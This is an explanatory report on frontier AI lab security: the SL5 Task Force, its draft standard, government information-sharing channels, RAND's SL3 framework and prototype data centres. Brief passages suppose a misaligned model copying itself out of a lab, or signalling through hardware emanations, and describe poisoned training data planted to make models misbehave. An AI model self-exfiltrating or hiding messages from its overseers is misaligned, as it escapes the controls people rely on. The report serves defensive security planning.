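### Project or separate organisation?

Thiergart's new post at Security Level 5, listed by MATS, suggests that the task force has very probably separated from the institute. Rezi's *Recruiter at Security Level 5*, a job advertisement, describes an "AI security nonprofit" in the San Francisco Bay Area that works with AI labs and US intelligence agencies, is tripling its staff and hopes to build a full-scale SL5 data centre in 2027. A job-board copy of an advertisement is weak evidence of legal status, but it suggests a charity rather than a company.

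The institute's recent publications also suggest a split from SL5. When the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) announced two new research centres in September, it listed its continuing work on AI but did not mention SL5. However, a staff profile, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lisa Thiergart*, still gives Thiergart's title as senior director there. This is weaker evidence than the rest because organisations often leave old profiles online. Neither body seems to have announced a split, and its date is unclear.

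After the separation, the labs are joining an organisation with its own design to develop and defend. Security Level 5 therefore has a stake in what engineers say when it invites them to criticise a requirement. The institute, the previous host, had many other projects and no data centre to build.

### The July 2025 exercise

The right people can meet and still not understand each other. In July 2025 the institute held a crisis exercise in the Rocky Mountains for leaders from AI labs, former senior government officials and civil society leaders. The organisers kept adding complications and gave AI tools a growing role in the group's decisions.

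The exercise went badly. According to the chief executive's letter in the annual report, the industry participants kept looking to the government side to understand the AI tools and use them to act decisively. The government side answered that industry had the experts, and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy.

The organisers wondered afterwards whether they had wasted their chance, but the feedback was more positive than they expected. A leader from a frontier lab told them that the meeting "had a profound influence on the direction of our research". A former defence official said that typical military wargames could not produce such insights, because companies do not routinely take part in them.

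The institute chose which comments to print, and annual reports are written partly to please donors. The account of the confusion is easier to believe, since it does not make the host look good. It is less clear how far the result applies to the government at the time, because the officials had all left office and their successors may know the tools better.

### What labs want from the government

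RAND examined the same relationship in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to improve lab security based on interviews with 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity community between January and March 2025. The interviewers asked which security measures labs found hardest and where the government could offer something nobody else could. The sample is too small and mixed to show how common a view is among labs, but the interviews identified several kinds of help worth exploring.

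One was intelligence about attackers. Interviewees complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies offering contact was confusing. One industry expert said the government shared too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that could guide executives. A list of hackers' internet addresses helps a security team block one campaign, while an assessment that a foreign state has prioritized stealing model weights could justify spending on a new building.

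Labs could also use the government's teams of authorised attackers, known as red teams. Labs already hire private firms to do this work, but several providers' websites suggested to RAND that the tests typically last two to three months. CISA's red team once spent eight months on one federal agency, imitating a sophisticated state attacker. Government teams can also copy methods they know about only from classified intelligence.

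But there are too few of these teams, and CISA's teams lost staff in early 2025. Labs may also hesitate to let officials into networks full of trade secrets, where the officials might find faults that lead to more scrutiny. RAND suggests starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the attackers work openly alongside the lab's defenders.

Staff vetting is the most sensitive kind of help. RAND describes three versions:

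- **Full clearances** for researchers in sensitive roles. Only US citizens could get them, and the agency that handles clearances already has a backlog.
- **Partial background checks** without a formal clearance. These might cover foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.
- **Name checks** against security databases, with the lab receiving only a pass or a fail. A former programme for chemical plants worked in a similar way and identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. A false match, though, could cost an innocent applicant a job.

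A nonprofit can't supply any of this itself, because it has no spies and no access to the databases, but it can find out what labs need and put the request to officials in a form they can use. RAND recommends starting with a dialogue where labs say what information they want and the government says what it could share. The institute has already done a little of this. It drew on the task force's research when it answered a request for information from NIST's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI.

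### How a classified warning could reach a lab

RAND outlines the route with the example of a phishing campaign, in which attackers send lab employees messages meant to trick them into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

1. An intelligence agency learns of the campaign and writes a "tearline", a declassified version of the warning that omits sensitive sources.
2. It sends the tearline to a lead federal agency, which passes it to the labs' security teams.
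3. The labs search their systems for the signs it describes and report back, even if they find nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the reports, removes identifying details and shares the results with the intelligence agencies.
5. The labs that found signs of the attack receive further details.

A lab's report that it found nothing is still useful because it helps show how far the campaign has spread. The last step works only if someone in government keeps a record of which lab reported what. A lab therefore still has to trust at least one agency, even if names are removed from the shared results.

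The process also depends on an intelligence agency already looking for the campaign. RAND suggests reviewing how threats to AI labs rank in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what US intelligence agencies collect.

**Classification** can keep a useful warning from reaching a lab. An agency trying to protect a source may remove so much that the rest is useless. Alternatively, some lab employees can be given clearances to read the original and discuss it more fully, but they need access to a special secure room and cannot share what they learn with most of their colleagues. A cleared security chief might learn that a supplier's equipment is compromised and be unable to tell the engineers why they have to remove it. Google and some other large companies already handle classified material, but younger labs may not have the facilities.

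Reporting back can expose labs to **liability**, because a lab that admits to finding an intruder creates a record that customers, shareholders or regulators might use against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share certain threat information in the ways it sets out. RAND proposed that Congress clarify that this protection covers AI labs and weaknesses specific to AI. The existing law covers a method of extracting secrets from a model less obviously than a hacker's internet address, which it easily covers.

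Congress also let the law expire in September 2025 and revived it in November for only a few months, so a lab's lawyers had little reason to rely on it for a lasting arrangement.

**Competition law** matters most when labs talk to each other. US antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, and a meeting where rivals discuss suppliers, costs and release dates could look like collusion. The 2015 law exempts exchanges of cyber threat information made for security purposes, so one lab could warn another about the phishing campaign while that exemption was in force. An agreement by all the labs to delay new models until they had installed a particular device would carry much more legal risk. An intermediary should be able to reduce the risk by keeping the discussion technical and publishing the results, but it cannot grant immunity.

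### Existing channels

Labs already have a way to warn each other. According to RAND, the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and high-risk capabilities. Small groups like this can pass on relevant warnings quickly, and a company reluctant to report an incident to the government may be willing to tell its peers. But a group of companies has no intelligence service, and sharing among members does not by itself pass warnings to or from government agencies.

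An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI could connect labs and agencies. Many industries have an ISAC, through which companies exchange warnings with each other and with the government. The Trump administration proposed one for AI in July 2025. RAND thought it might start as a special interest group within the existing ISAC for information technology, with a related body for hardware makers and other suppliers. More than a year after the proposal, it is unclear whether the AI centre has opened.

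Even if it has, labs might not use it much. RAND cites a 2019 survey of IT practitioners whose organisations used threat intelligence, in which only 17% named an ISAC or similar body as their main source and about as few named a government programme. RAND also cautions that more information can make security worse if it buries the warnings that matter.

In 2024, MITRE launched an incident-sharing scheme in which organisations report attacks on AI systems and participants can learn from anonymised accounts of them. The scheme works better for lessons that many users of AI can apply than for urgent warnings meant for a handful of labs.

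The people who run these schemes are still working out a common vocabulary. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents, partly to explore definitions and a taxonomy, with speakers from the Frontier Model Forum, MITRE and Google. Until organisations agree on what counts as an incident, their reports will be hard to combine.

In July 2026 the government launched its own channel, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that engineers from industry and government check the reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and fix them, so that companies don't duplicate work. Officials would not say which companies were taking part. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the questions companies should consider before joining.

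| Channel | Who exchanges information | What it mainly carries | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and high-risk capabilities | Announced March 2025 |
| AI information-sharing centre | Labs and government, possibly also suppliers | Threats to AI systems | Proposed July 2025; unclear whether it has opened |
| MITRE's incident sharing | Organisations that build or use AI | Anonymised accounts of attacks on AI systems | Launched 2024 |
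| Gold Eagle | AI developers, infrastructure operators and agencies | Software flaws that AI models find | Launched July 2026 |

Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI can find in other people's software, so it protects banks and hospitals more directly than it protects model weights. Neither Gold Eagle nor any of the other channels is mainly used to pass on classified warnings about spies.

RAND's route for such a warning also depends on a single lead agency, and the US government has not chosen one. RAND considered CAISI, CISA and the NSA, and thought CISA or the NSA might be better suited to intelligence-based work. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that the agency has no visible part in a newer White House task force on AI security. A month later, experts quoted in *As the White House touts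 its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Others want CISA to be the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August proposal to give CISA that role and to give AI the same formal status as sectors such as energy. The status would bring practical benefits, since government red teams already offer free tests to critical infrastructure companies. It could also give labs a clearer place in ANCHOR-CI, a set of councils through which CISA consults infrastructure operators. CISA created the councils in July 2026 for an initial two years, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026).

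### Why not talk directly?

Labs and agencies often talk to each other without an intermediary. Microsoft and Google take part in classified intelligence-sharing, and CAISI tests models before release. Direct contact is better for urgent warnings. If the NSA finds an intruder in a lab's network, going through a nonprofit would delay the warning, and the nonprofit could not declassify the evidence.

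Direct contact works less well for questions that concern every lab. If each lab privately asked an agency how strongly it must protect its model weights, officials, perhaps in different offices, would have to answer several times, and no lab would know whether a rival had been given a looser requirement. A task force can ask once, let engineers from several labs raise objections, and publish the result.

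A lab could also get much of the same advice in private by hiring former officials, as some labs already do. But few people have the right experience, and a smaller lab might not be able to hire any of them. The advice they give one lab also doesn't reach the others.

A lab may also tell an intermediary things it would rather not tell the government, especially since the export-control dispute of June 2026. But government specialists sit in the SL5 Task Force's working groups, so a lab would be unwise to reveal a specific vulnerability there. It can more safely say that nobody in the industry knows how to vet foreign researchers, or how to train a model across several sites without weakening security, which is enough information for writing a standard but not for responding to an attack.

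If the government chose a lead agency, sent warnings that labs could use, and gave lasting protection to the information labs reported, labs would have less need for nonprofits to pass on information. They might still want help agreeing on requirements and testing designs.

For now, more nonprofits are entering the field. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington organisation meant to be a "translation layer" between AI developers and the national security agencies. Isaac Harris, a former naval officer and Pentagon adviser, leads it, and Jeremy Pelter, a former acting Secretary of Commerce, is its chief operating officer. Its first projects include work on securing advanced models and on how the military tests and uses them, so it overlaps only partly with the SL5 Task Force. RAND's interviewees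 had already said that companies had too many contacts in government and did not know which one to call, and the institute will have to avoid adding to that problem.

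## Writing a shared security standard

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns the results of the task force's workshops into requirements that any lab can read. Labs already had plenty of security standards, but those were written for ordinary offices and data centres.

### Gaps in the existing standards

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published *Data Center Security Standards for AI* a few weeks earlier, in February 2026. It surveyed widely used standards, including NIST SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, looking for assumptions that fail in a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It concluded that these standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply there.

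One such assumption is that security teams can look for intruders where they usually do, in the traffic entering or leaving a data centre. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the AI chips. Its volume makes normal inspection impractical, and the chip-to-chip network has no obvious place for inspection equipment.

A lab saves copies of a half-trained model, called checkpoints, so that it can resume training after a crash. Each checkpoint is also a portable version of the model that someone could steal. The foundation recommends guarding checkpoint storage as strictly as the most privileged systems. It recommends similar care for the management network, which administrators use to restart machines and update their built-in software, because an intruder there could spread across the whole cluster.

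The other gaps are partly economic. AI chips come from so few suppliers that buyers have little leverage to demand better security. Shutting down a cluster to investigate a break-in also wastes expensive computing time, which makes it tempting to keep the cluster running. Outside classified buildings, the standards rarely require protection against spies who read the signals that equipment gives off.

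Labs therefore have to treat an AI cluster as an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, so outsiders have no consistent way to assess them. Others have since begun to fill the gaps. In June, the European standards body ETSI published requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). The requirements include keeping different users' work separate on shared AI chips and protecting models while they run. NIST has also drafted an analysis of AI data centre security.

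The SL5 draft covers some of the foundation's gaps in detail, especially chips and stray signals. It has no dedicated control for the management network and no common vocabulary for AI security incidents. A lab could probably deal with both fairly quickly, while the task force wrote its first version around measures that take years.

### Adding to NIST's catalogue

The foundation recommended writing overlays on existing standards, and the task force had chosen the same approach. An overlay adds to or changes the controls in an existing catalogue for a particular use. NIST SP 800-53 suits this well because many of its controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in.

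For example, one control requires an organisation to install access control vestibules at "organization-defined locations". These vestibules, often called mantraps, are small spaces between two interlocking doors that stop someone from slipping in behind an employee. The SL5 draft repeats NIST's wording and defines the locations as every entrance to and exit from the protected area. It also adds its own guidance, which calls for sensors that detect a second person.

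Some additions stretch a control further. NIST has a control against malicious code, meaning viruses and similar programs. The task force extends it to poisoned training data, which is text or images that an attacker has planted to make a model misbehave. A lab can then use its existing procedures for handling alerts and false alarms, but it still needs a way to detect the poisoned data.

The task force gives three reasons for using an overlay. High-security organisations already know and trust SP 800-53, those that use it can adopt the additions more easily, and the format clearly shows what is new. Federal agencies generally select their controls from SP 800-53, as MITRE notes in its guidance on securing AI systems. Contractors have to implement it under federal procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework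 For AI Data Center Security*. A cloud company that sells to the government therefore has staff who know the controls and auditors who can check them. Officials can also read the SL5 additions without learning a lab's private terminology.

However, how easily a lab can adopt an overlay depends on the controls it builds on. NIST (2026) is writing its own AI overlays and assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests starting from the stricter "high" set. The complete SL5 standard will start higher still, from Impact Level 6 (IL6), which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle information classified as secret. A lab without a comparable system would have to build one in addition to adopting the overlay. The task force has yet to publish the detailed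 mapping between IL6 and SL5, so nobody can use version 0.1 as a complete checklist.

The draft contains 43 controls from ten families in NIST's catalogue. The web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, updated in June, has the same total. The largest groups cover systems and communications (11 controls) and supply chains (9). Procurement and system integrity have 5 each, access control has 4, and physical security and personnel have 3 each. Configuration, device identification and programme management have 1 each. The total excludes the rules for constructing buildings, which have no direct equivalent in the catalogue.

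Ten of the 43 mostly refer the reader to NIST's existing guidance on supply chains. NIST wants its own AI overlays to include only controls that need special treatment for AI, and some of the ten might not meet that test. But including the ten reminds a lab to start assessing its suppliers early.

### The attacker and the deadline

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attack operation comparable to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Over four years, the full budget would be $250,000 per person per year, so most of it could go on staff. The attackers would also have a state's existing infrastructure and the access to other people's systems that the state had gained over decades.

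The task force wants to protect more than model weights from these attackers. Its list includes research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model, and the model's answers, which a rival could use for distillation. Labs also have to prevent sabotage and keep the systems available. A misaligned model that tried to copy itself out of the lab would be a kind of insider threat, and many of the same defences would help against it, but the first version has no measures designed specifically for it.

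RAND's 2024 report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, lists labs' need to sell access to their models over the internet as one obstacle to SL5. The task force addresses this by planning mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research. Such a lab would gain more from using its best models for internal research than from selling access to them, so it could keep those models offline. The standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If labs still need to sell access to their most capable models at that point, the design becomes much less attractive.

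The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. In May 2025, Thiergart set a similar target of three years, ideally sooner. The first version therefore focuses on measures with long lead times, such as security features in chips and shielding in building walls. Multifactor login can wait because a lab could introduce it in the final months.

This makes the document easier to act on than it first appears. A lab could negotiate with chip makers and reserve suitable land without yet making its researchers work under SL5 rules. But a lab that intends to switch within six months must already have the building, chips and vetted staff, which probably account for most of the cost.

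### From the network to the supply chain

The task force divides its requirements into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security.

**Network.** The protected models are developed, trained and used internally on a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the machines that work directly with the weights. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively in an enclave. They have to test and cryptographically sign each program before it can run there. They can experiment more freely in the outer network. Code that the AI models write also runs in the outer network, in confined environments with few privileges.

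**Physical security.** All of the network's equipment, including user terminals, sits inside hardened rooms. Machines in the enclaves that process protected models also need shielded racks, partly because an advanced model might be able to send messages by varying the electronic signals its hardware gives off.

**Machine.** An AI chip normally sits in a host computer that manages it and can read its memory. SL5 treats the host as potentially hostile, so data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally and encrypts the results before the host can access them. The chip also runs only signed code. An attacker might still combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. The task force names two promising remedies, but it doesn't know whether either would work for all the jobs a lab needs to run. It also lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available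 in time.

**Personnel.** At the highest tier of the vetting scheme, nobody works alone.

**Supply chain.** Labs have to inspect hardware for tampering and counterfeits, and know who supplies their suppliers. The task force treats outside data much like hardware, since an attacker can tamper with either before it reaches the lab. Labs hold new data in a separate staging area while automated tools scan it for signs of poisoning. People then review what the tools flagged, or a sample if there is too much to review in full.

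The data screening is the weakest part of the scheme, as the draft acknowledges. It says the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and it lists whether reliable detection is achievable at all among its main open questions. If the tools miss a poisoned document, no reviewer sees it, and it enters the lab with apparent approval. The draft requires labs to invest in detection research and to record which version of the tools checked each piece of data, so they can recheck it when the tools improve. Rechecking would help a lab find poisoned data it had missed, but perhaps only after it had trained a model on that data.

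### A limit on how fast data can leave

The most distinctive network requirement is a physical cap on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The cap works because a model's weights are far larger than the text the model produces. Even if an intruder took complete control of the enclave's software, the hardware would still limit how fast the weights could leave.

The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Stealing it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

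The cap also limits legitimate work. The last column of the table assumes six bytes for an English word and its space, with no compression.

| Outbound cap | Time to copy out one terabyte | Text that could leave each second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | About 20 million words |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | About 200,000 words |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About 20,000 words |
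| 85 kilobits per second | 3 years | About 1,800 words |

Under the standard, each lab chooses its own cap based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The standard lists the exact thresholds as an open question. A fixed number would be hard to justify for models of very different sizes, but without one, two labs could both claim to have a cap even if stealing a model would take an afternoon at one and years at the other.

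The choice is harder because the assumed attacker can spend years on its target. It can wait 93 days, or about 46 if it stores each weight in half a byte, at some loss of quality. The task force wants the cap to work even if nobody notices the theft, which points towards the bottom row of the table. But the model would be three years old when the last of it arrived, and might not be worth much by then. A lab that trusts its monitoring could reasonably accept a looser cap, but it would then rely on the monitoring as well as the hardware.

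A lab can use less of its allowance by processing more of the model's output inside the enclave. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results, or sending out only a plan for an experiment for a less capable model outside to carry out. These methods work well for text. If the lab needs large outputs, such as video, or if the model is small, the output is no longer much smaller than the model, and the lab needs another defence.

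Training one model at several sites is much harder under this rule. Typically, each site works on different data, and the sites then exchange the adjustments they calculate, called gradients. The simplest method uses one adjustment per weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model. For a one-terabyte model, a single exchange would take 93 days at 1 megabit per second. At 1 gigabit per second it would take 2.2 hours, but 10,000 exchanges would still take about two and a half years. Compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often would shorten this time, but the reduction in data would have to be enormous at the tighter caps.

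The draft also forbids direct network links between enclaves at different sites. Data that exceeds the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. The draft describes one speculative way to train under this rule, in which sites practise tasks separately and exchange gradients by courier once a day. One terabyte a day equals a constant connection of about 93 megabits per second, and a courier could carry many terabytes. The main drawback would be the wait between exchanges, since a 100-day training run would have only about 100 of them. A lab would have to find a training method that works with so few exchanges, or build a single site large enough for the whole run.

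The authors are unsure whether long-distance connections can ever be secure enough against a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They ask for evidence on this, and for ideas about training by courier if they can't be. They also don't know whether commercially available encryption devices are adequate. The NSA certifies stronger ones, known as Type 1, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

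The answer would also affect the outer SL5 network, which relies on encrypted links, for example to connect a data centre to researchers in San Francisco. The most sensitive files would not normally travel over those links, but some research would. If encrypted links are too weak for model weights, a lab would have to work out which of its other secrets they can safely carry.

### AI705 and the building

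Intelligence agencies already have rules for buildings that foreign spies might target. ICD 705 sets the requirements for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building for highly classified material. SCIFs have to meet precise construction specifications and pass tests once finished, according to the Security Industry Association (2026). The March draft suggested that SL5 might need an updated version of ICD 705 that also covers AI data centres and their attached secure offices.

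AI705 appears to be that addition. Luis Cosio of the task force presented it on 23 July at a workshop organised by NIST (2026). The talk's title describes it as an overlay on ICD 705 that covers secure work areas and protection against emanations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which publishes ICD 705, gave the workshop's opening remarks. The task force was therefore presenting to the people who would have to agree to any official revision, though the office's participation does not amount to approval of AI705.

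The SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, the standard's chapter on buildings, carries over the intelligence rules. It divides a site into Red Zones, where equipment can reach protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier, with soundproofing against eavesdroppers. The chapter forbids windows unless safety codes require them, and pipes, cables and air ducts must not leave gaps.

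Red Zones also need protection against TEMPEST, the NSA's code name for the risk that an attacker could pick up the signals a device gives off and reconstruct what it was processing (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026, *Background on TEMPEST*). Builders line the rooms with shielding that blocks radio signals, and they filter the power supply because changes in electricity use can also reveal information. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, so a researcher in a Red Zone could not join a video call from their desk.

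When an alarm goes off, guards have 15 minutes to respond if the sensitive material is locked in approved containers and 5 minutes if it isn't. A running AI server can't be locked in a safe, so the 5-minute limit would presumably apply. This could affect where a lab builds, since a remote site would need its own guards.

The task force goes beyond the intelligence agencies' rules in one respect. SL5 requires armoured or alarmed cable routes for all traffic from a Weight Enclave, even if it is encrypted, while a SCIF needs them only for unencrypted traffic that leaves the secure area.

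Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, plans a facility of about 329,000 square feet, including a two-storey data centre, that will strictly follow the government rules in ICD 705. This is good evidence that the rules can work for a big data centre, but weaker evidence that a private lab could build several much larger ones on a commercial schedule.

A government official accredits a SCIF, but under SL5 the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve the building. That person would be under pressure to let a very expensive data centre open on time. The task force lists it as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An outside assessor would help, but would need to see exactly how the lab protects itself.

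### Vetting staff privately

A thief with an accomplice inside may not need to defeat the shielding. The task force addresses this risk with the Sensitivity Levels framework, which assigns every job to one of five tiers, from SenL-1 to SenL-5.

| Tier | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline background checks, a confidentiality agreement, new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Somewhat greater access, with periodic criminal-record checks and account audits as at SenL-1 |
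| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references, advance notice of travel, two-person approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5 | Custody of model weights, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the job, new screening every 13 months |

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for people who need a US security clearance. A lab can check the answers only against sources a private company may lawfully use. It can call a former employer, but it can't ask an intelligence agency whether the applicant's business partner works for a foreign state. The most capable attackers would prepare a candidate whose public records looked normal, so private vetting is weakest against the people SL5 is mainly meant to stop.

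The task force compensates by limiting what one person can do. Two people must approve important operations on the weights, and at least one of them must hold SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A spy would need to recruit or deceive a second person, which is harder but still possible over several years.

The escort rule could be very disruptive. Every terminal on the SL5 network is in a Red Zone, so under the March wording even a SenL-4 researcher would need a SenL-5 colleague nearby all day. A lab would have to put most of its researchers through the strictest vetting or employ many escorts. The revised screening control in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* refers instead to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, which far fewer people need. If the final standard applies the escort rule only to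 Weight Enclaves, the rule will be much less disruptive.

The revision also gives labs two possible routes. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to clear. The task force considers this the strongest option, but it may need a new law. The other is the private framework, which labs can use alone, although it would benefit greatly from information the government holds. Labs can therefore begin private vetting before anyone knows whether it can be enough for SL5.

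Two legal problems also remain. The task force has no settled way to vet foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, which matters because labs recruit internationally. It also doesn't know how much monitoring is feasible under the privacy laws of states such as California and Illinois. Many AI researchers work in California, so its privacy laws could limit the scheme where labs need it most.

### RAND's SL3 framework

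*Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (RAND, August 2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, to protect model weights against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed them for labs to introduce gradually over six to twelve months.

| | SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | RAND's SL3 framework |
|---|---|---|
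| Published | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Attacker | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Organised criminals and insiders |
| Controls | 43, with many more to follow | 262 |
| Time | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then activated within six months | Six to twelve months |
| What comes first | Buildings, chips and vetting | Measures a lab can introduce step by step |

The SL5 document lists about a sixth as many controls as SL3, but it covers only the slowest parts of a much larger standard, and one of its controls can mean redesigning a chip, so the counts are a poor measure of how demanding each level is. RAND's 262 controls are a better guide to how much ordinary security work a lab has to do before the unusual measures are worth having, since an attacker will not bother with radio signals if a stolen password is enough.

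The two documents also make different assumptions about timing. The task force expects the most capable states to make AI labs a top priority at around the time AI begins to automate research. The Institute for Security and Technology said that labs would probably reach that point before they reached SL5 unless something changed. If that is right, waiting for clear evidence of an attack by one of these states would leave too little time to design new chips. If it is wrong, a lab may have paid for shielded buildings it didn't need, though it would still be better protected against weaker attackers.

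RAND's framework depends less on forecasts. The criminals and disgruntled employees it guards against already exist, and a lab that started in January 2027 could finish between July 2027 and January 2028. The framework also seems more feasible because it does not depend on chips that nobody sells yet. RAND's separate work on protecting research methods found that measures at the lower security levels were close to good industry practice, and that most frontier developers might already be implementing them. But a lab that stops at SL3 accepts that a capable state could probably steal its model.

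According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), operators could build SL5 facilities today, rather than in several years, from proven technologies, including devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND proposes these facilities for national security and emergency response. They would only run finished models, so they would avoid the problem of training across several sites and the constant changes that researchers make to experimental systems. SL5 therefore looks feasible now for this narrow purpose, but much less certain for a whole lab that wants to keep its pace of research.

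RAND and the task force appear to know each other's work well. Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay at NIST's July workshop, and RAND's Jair Aguirre presented the SL3 standard right after. Neither document is designed for SL4, the level meant to stop routine operations by leading state groups. A lab is much more likely to face a routine operation of this kind than a billion-dollar one. A lab that completed RAND's SL3 controls in 2027 would have no equivalent list for SL4, and would have to derive one from RAND's 2024 report or adopt parts of SL5 early.

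It is probably most practical for a lab to start on SL3 and SL5 at the same time, with different people. Its existing security team can work through the SL3 controls while the people who buy chips and plan buildings use the SL5 draft. The second group's work is more urgent, because a lab that signs a chip contract without the SL5 features may have to wait for the next generation of chips to get them.

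## Building reference technology that any lab can copy

Nobody has yet built a data centre to meet the SL5 draft's requirements, so a lab that adopted the draft today would be the first to find out how they work together. The SL5 team wants to build one first so that labs can learn from its mistakes. The team's prototypes are reference technology, meaning working designs, devices or tools that others may copy, built to show that a requirement can be met.

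For example, the standard requires a cap on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave but does not provide a device to enforce it. Researchers could publish a calculation of how much protection a cap gives, and a company could sell a box that enforces one, with a warranty and support. Reference technology would be a working box together with the drawings, code, parts list and test results that another engineer needs to build a second one. Whoever copies the box would still have to buy the parts and fix any faults themselves.

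RAND's August design for data centres that only run finished models is closer to a research paper, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. It also acknowledges that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access would make these data centres unsuitable for most uses.

### What nobody knows until someone builds it

A security requirement is weak when nobody has built what it requires, because its cost is a guess. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires shielded racks that weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The task force doesn't know whether labs need the full 100 decibels or could manage with less. To find out, someone has to put working AI servers in a shielded rack, with all the power cables and cooling pipes that pass through its walls, and measure what leaks.

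Failures are also hard to predict on paper. The draft requires two encryption devices in series on every link between sites, and the task force is still looking for a backup arrangement for devices that "fail closed", meaning they block all traffic when they break. If each device works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, one device would interrupt the link for about 9 hours a year and two for about 17.5. A lab could install a second pair, but it would then have twice as many devices to buy, update and defend.

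The effect on researchers may matter most. If approving each program takes 20 minutes, a researcher who wants to run 15 small experiments a day would face five hours of waiting. The researcher could do other work in the meantime or group the experiments, so the real loss might be much smaller. Developers of a prototype could measure the loss by giving researchers the same tasks on an ordinary network and on an isolated one.

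A prototype provides weaker evidence that the defences would stop a capable state. A foreign intelligence service with better tools might break in where a hired team failed. A small site also can't reproduce the traffic among tens of thousands of chips, or show whether private vetting would catch a well-prepared spy.

### What the SL5 team has built so far

From early on, the Institute for Security and Technology planned prototypes as the fourth step of the task force's work, after convening people, mapping the threats and finding the gaps. It promised "functional prototypes of new security measures", some of them for whole clusters of machines.

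The team's recruitment page for MATS, the best first-hand account of the mock data centre, describes the team as "currently prototyping mock SL5 datacenters" in coordination with frontier labs. Recruits could visit the data centre and physically test its components, which suggests that a real site exists or soon will. They could also work on the air gap (the separation from outside networks), measure researchers' productivity, design simple custom hardware and develop ways to attack the result.

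Simplify's *Security Level 5*, a profile on a job-listing site, calls the prototype Project MoAT and gives its size as 1–2 megawatts. The team's own descriptions on MATS and in its recruiter advertisement include neither detail. The profile also says the first version of the standard has 60 controls, but it has 43, so the profile's other figures may be unreliable.

If the size is right, the site is large enough for useful experiments. Assuming 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per AI chip, including cooling and other equipment, it could run roughly 500 to 1,300 chips. A one-gigawatt data centre would be 500 to 1,000 times larger.

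Security Level 5 has also published five code repositories on GitHub. Three are for an "agent gateway": the gateway itself, a demonstration and a dashboard. Judging by its name, the gateway is probably a checkpoint between AI agents and the systems they use, but the public listing doesn't describe it. A fourth repository contains a tool for transcribing and summarising sensitive meetings without sending the recording to a cloud service. The tool is modest, but a lab could use it without rebuilding anything.

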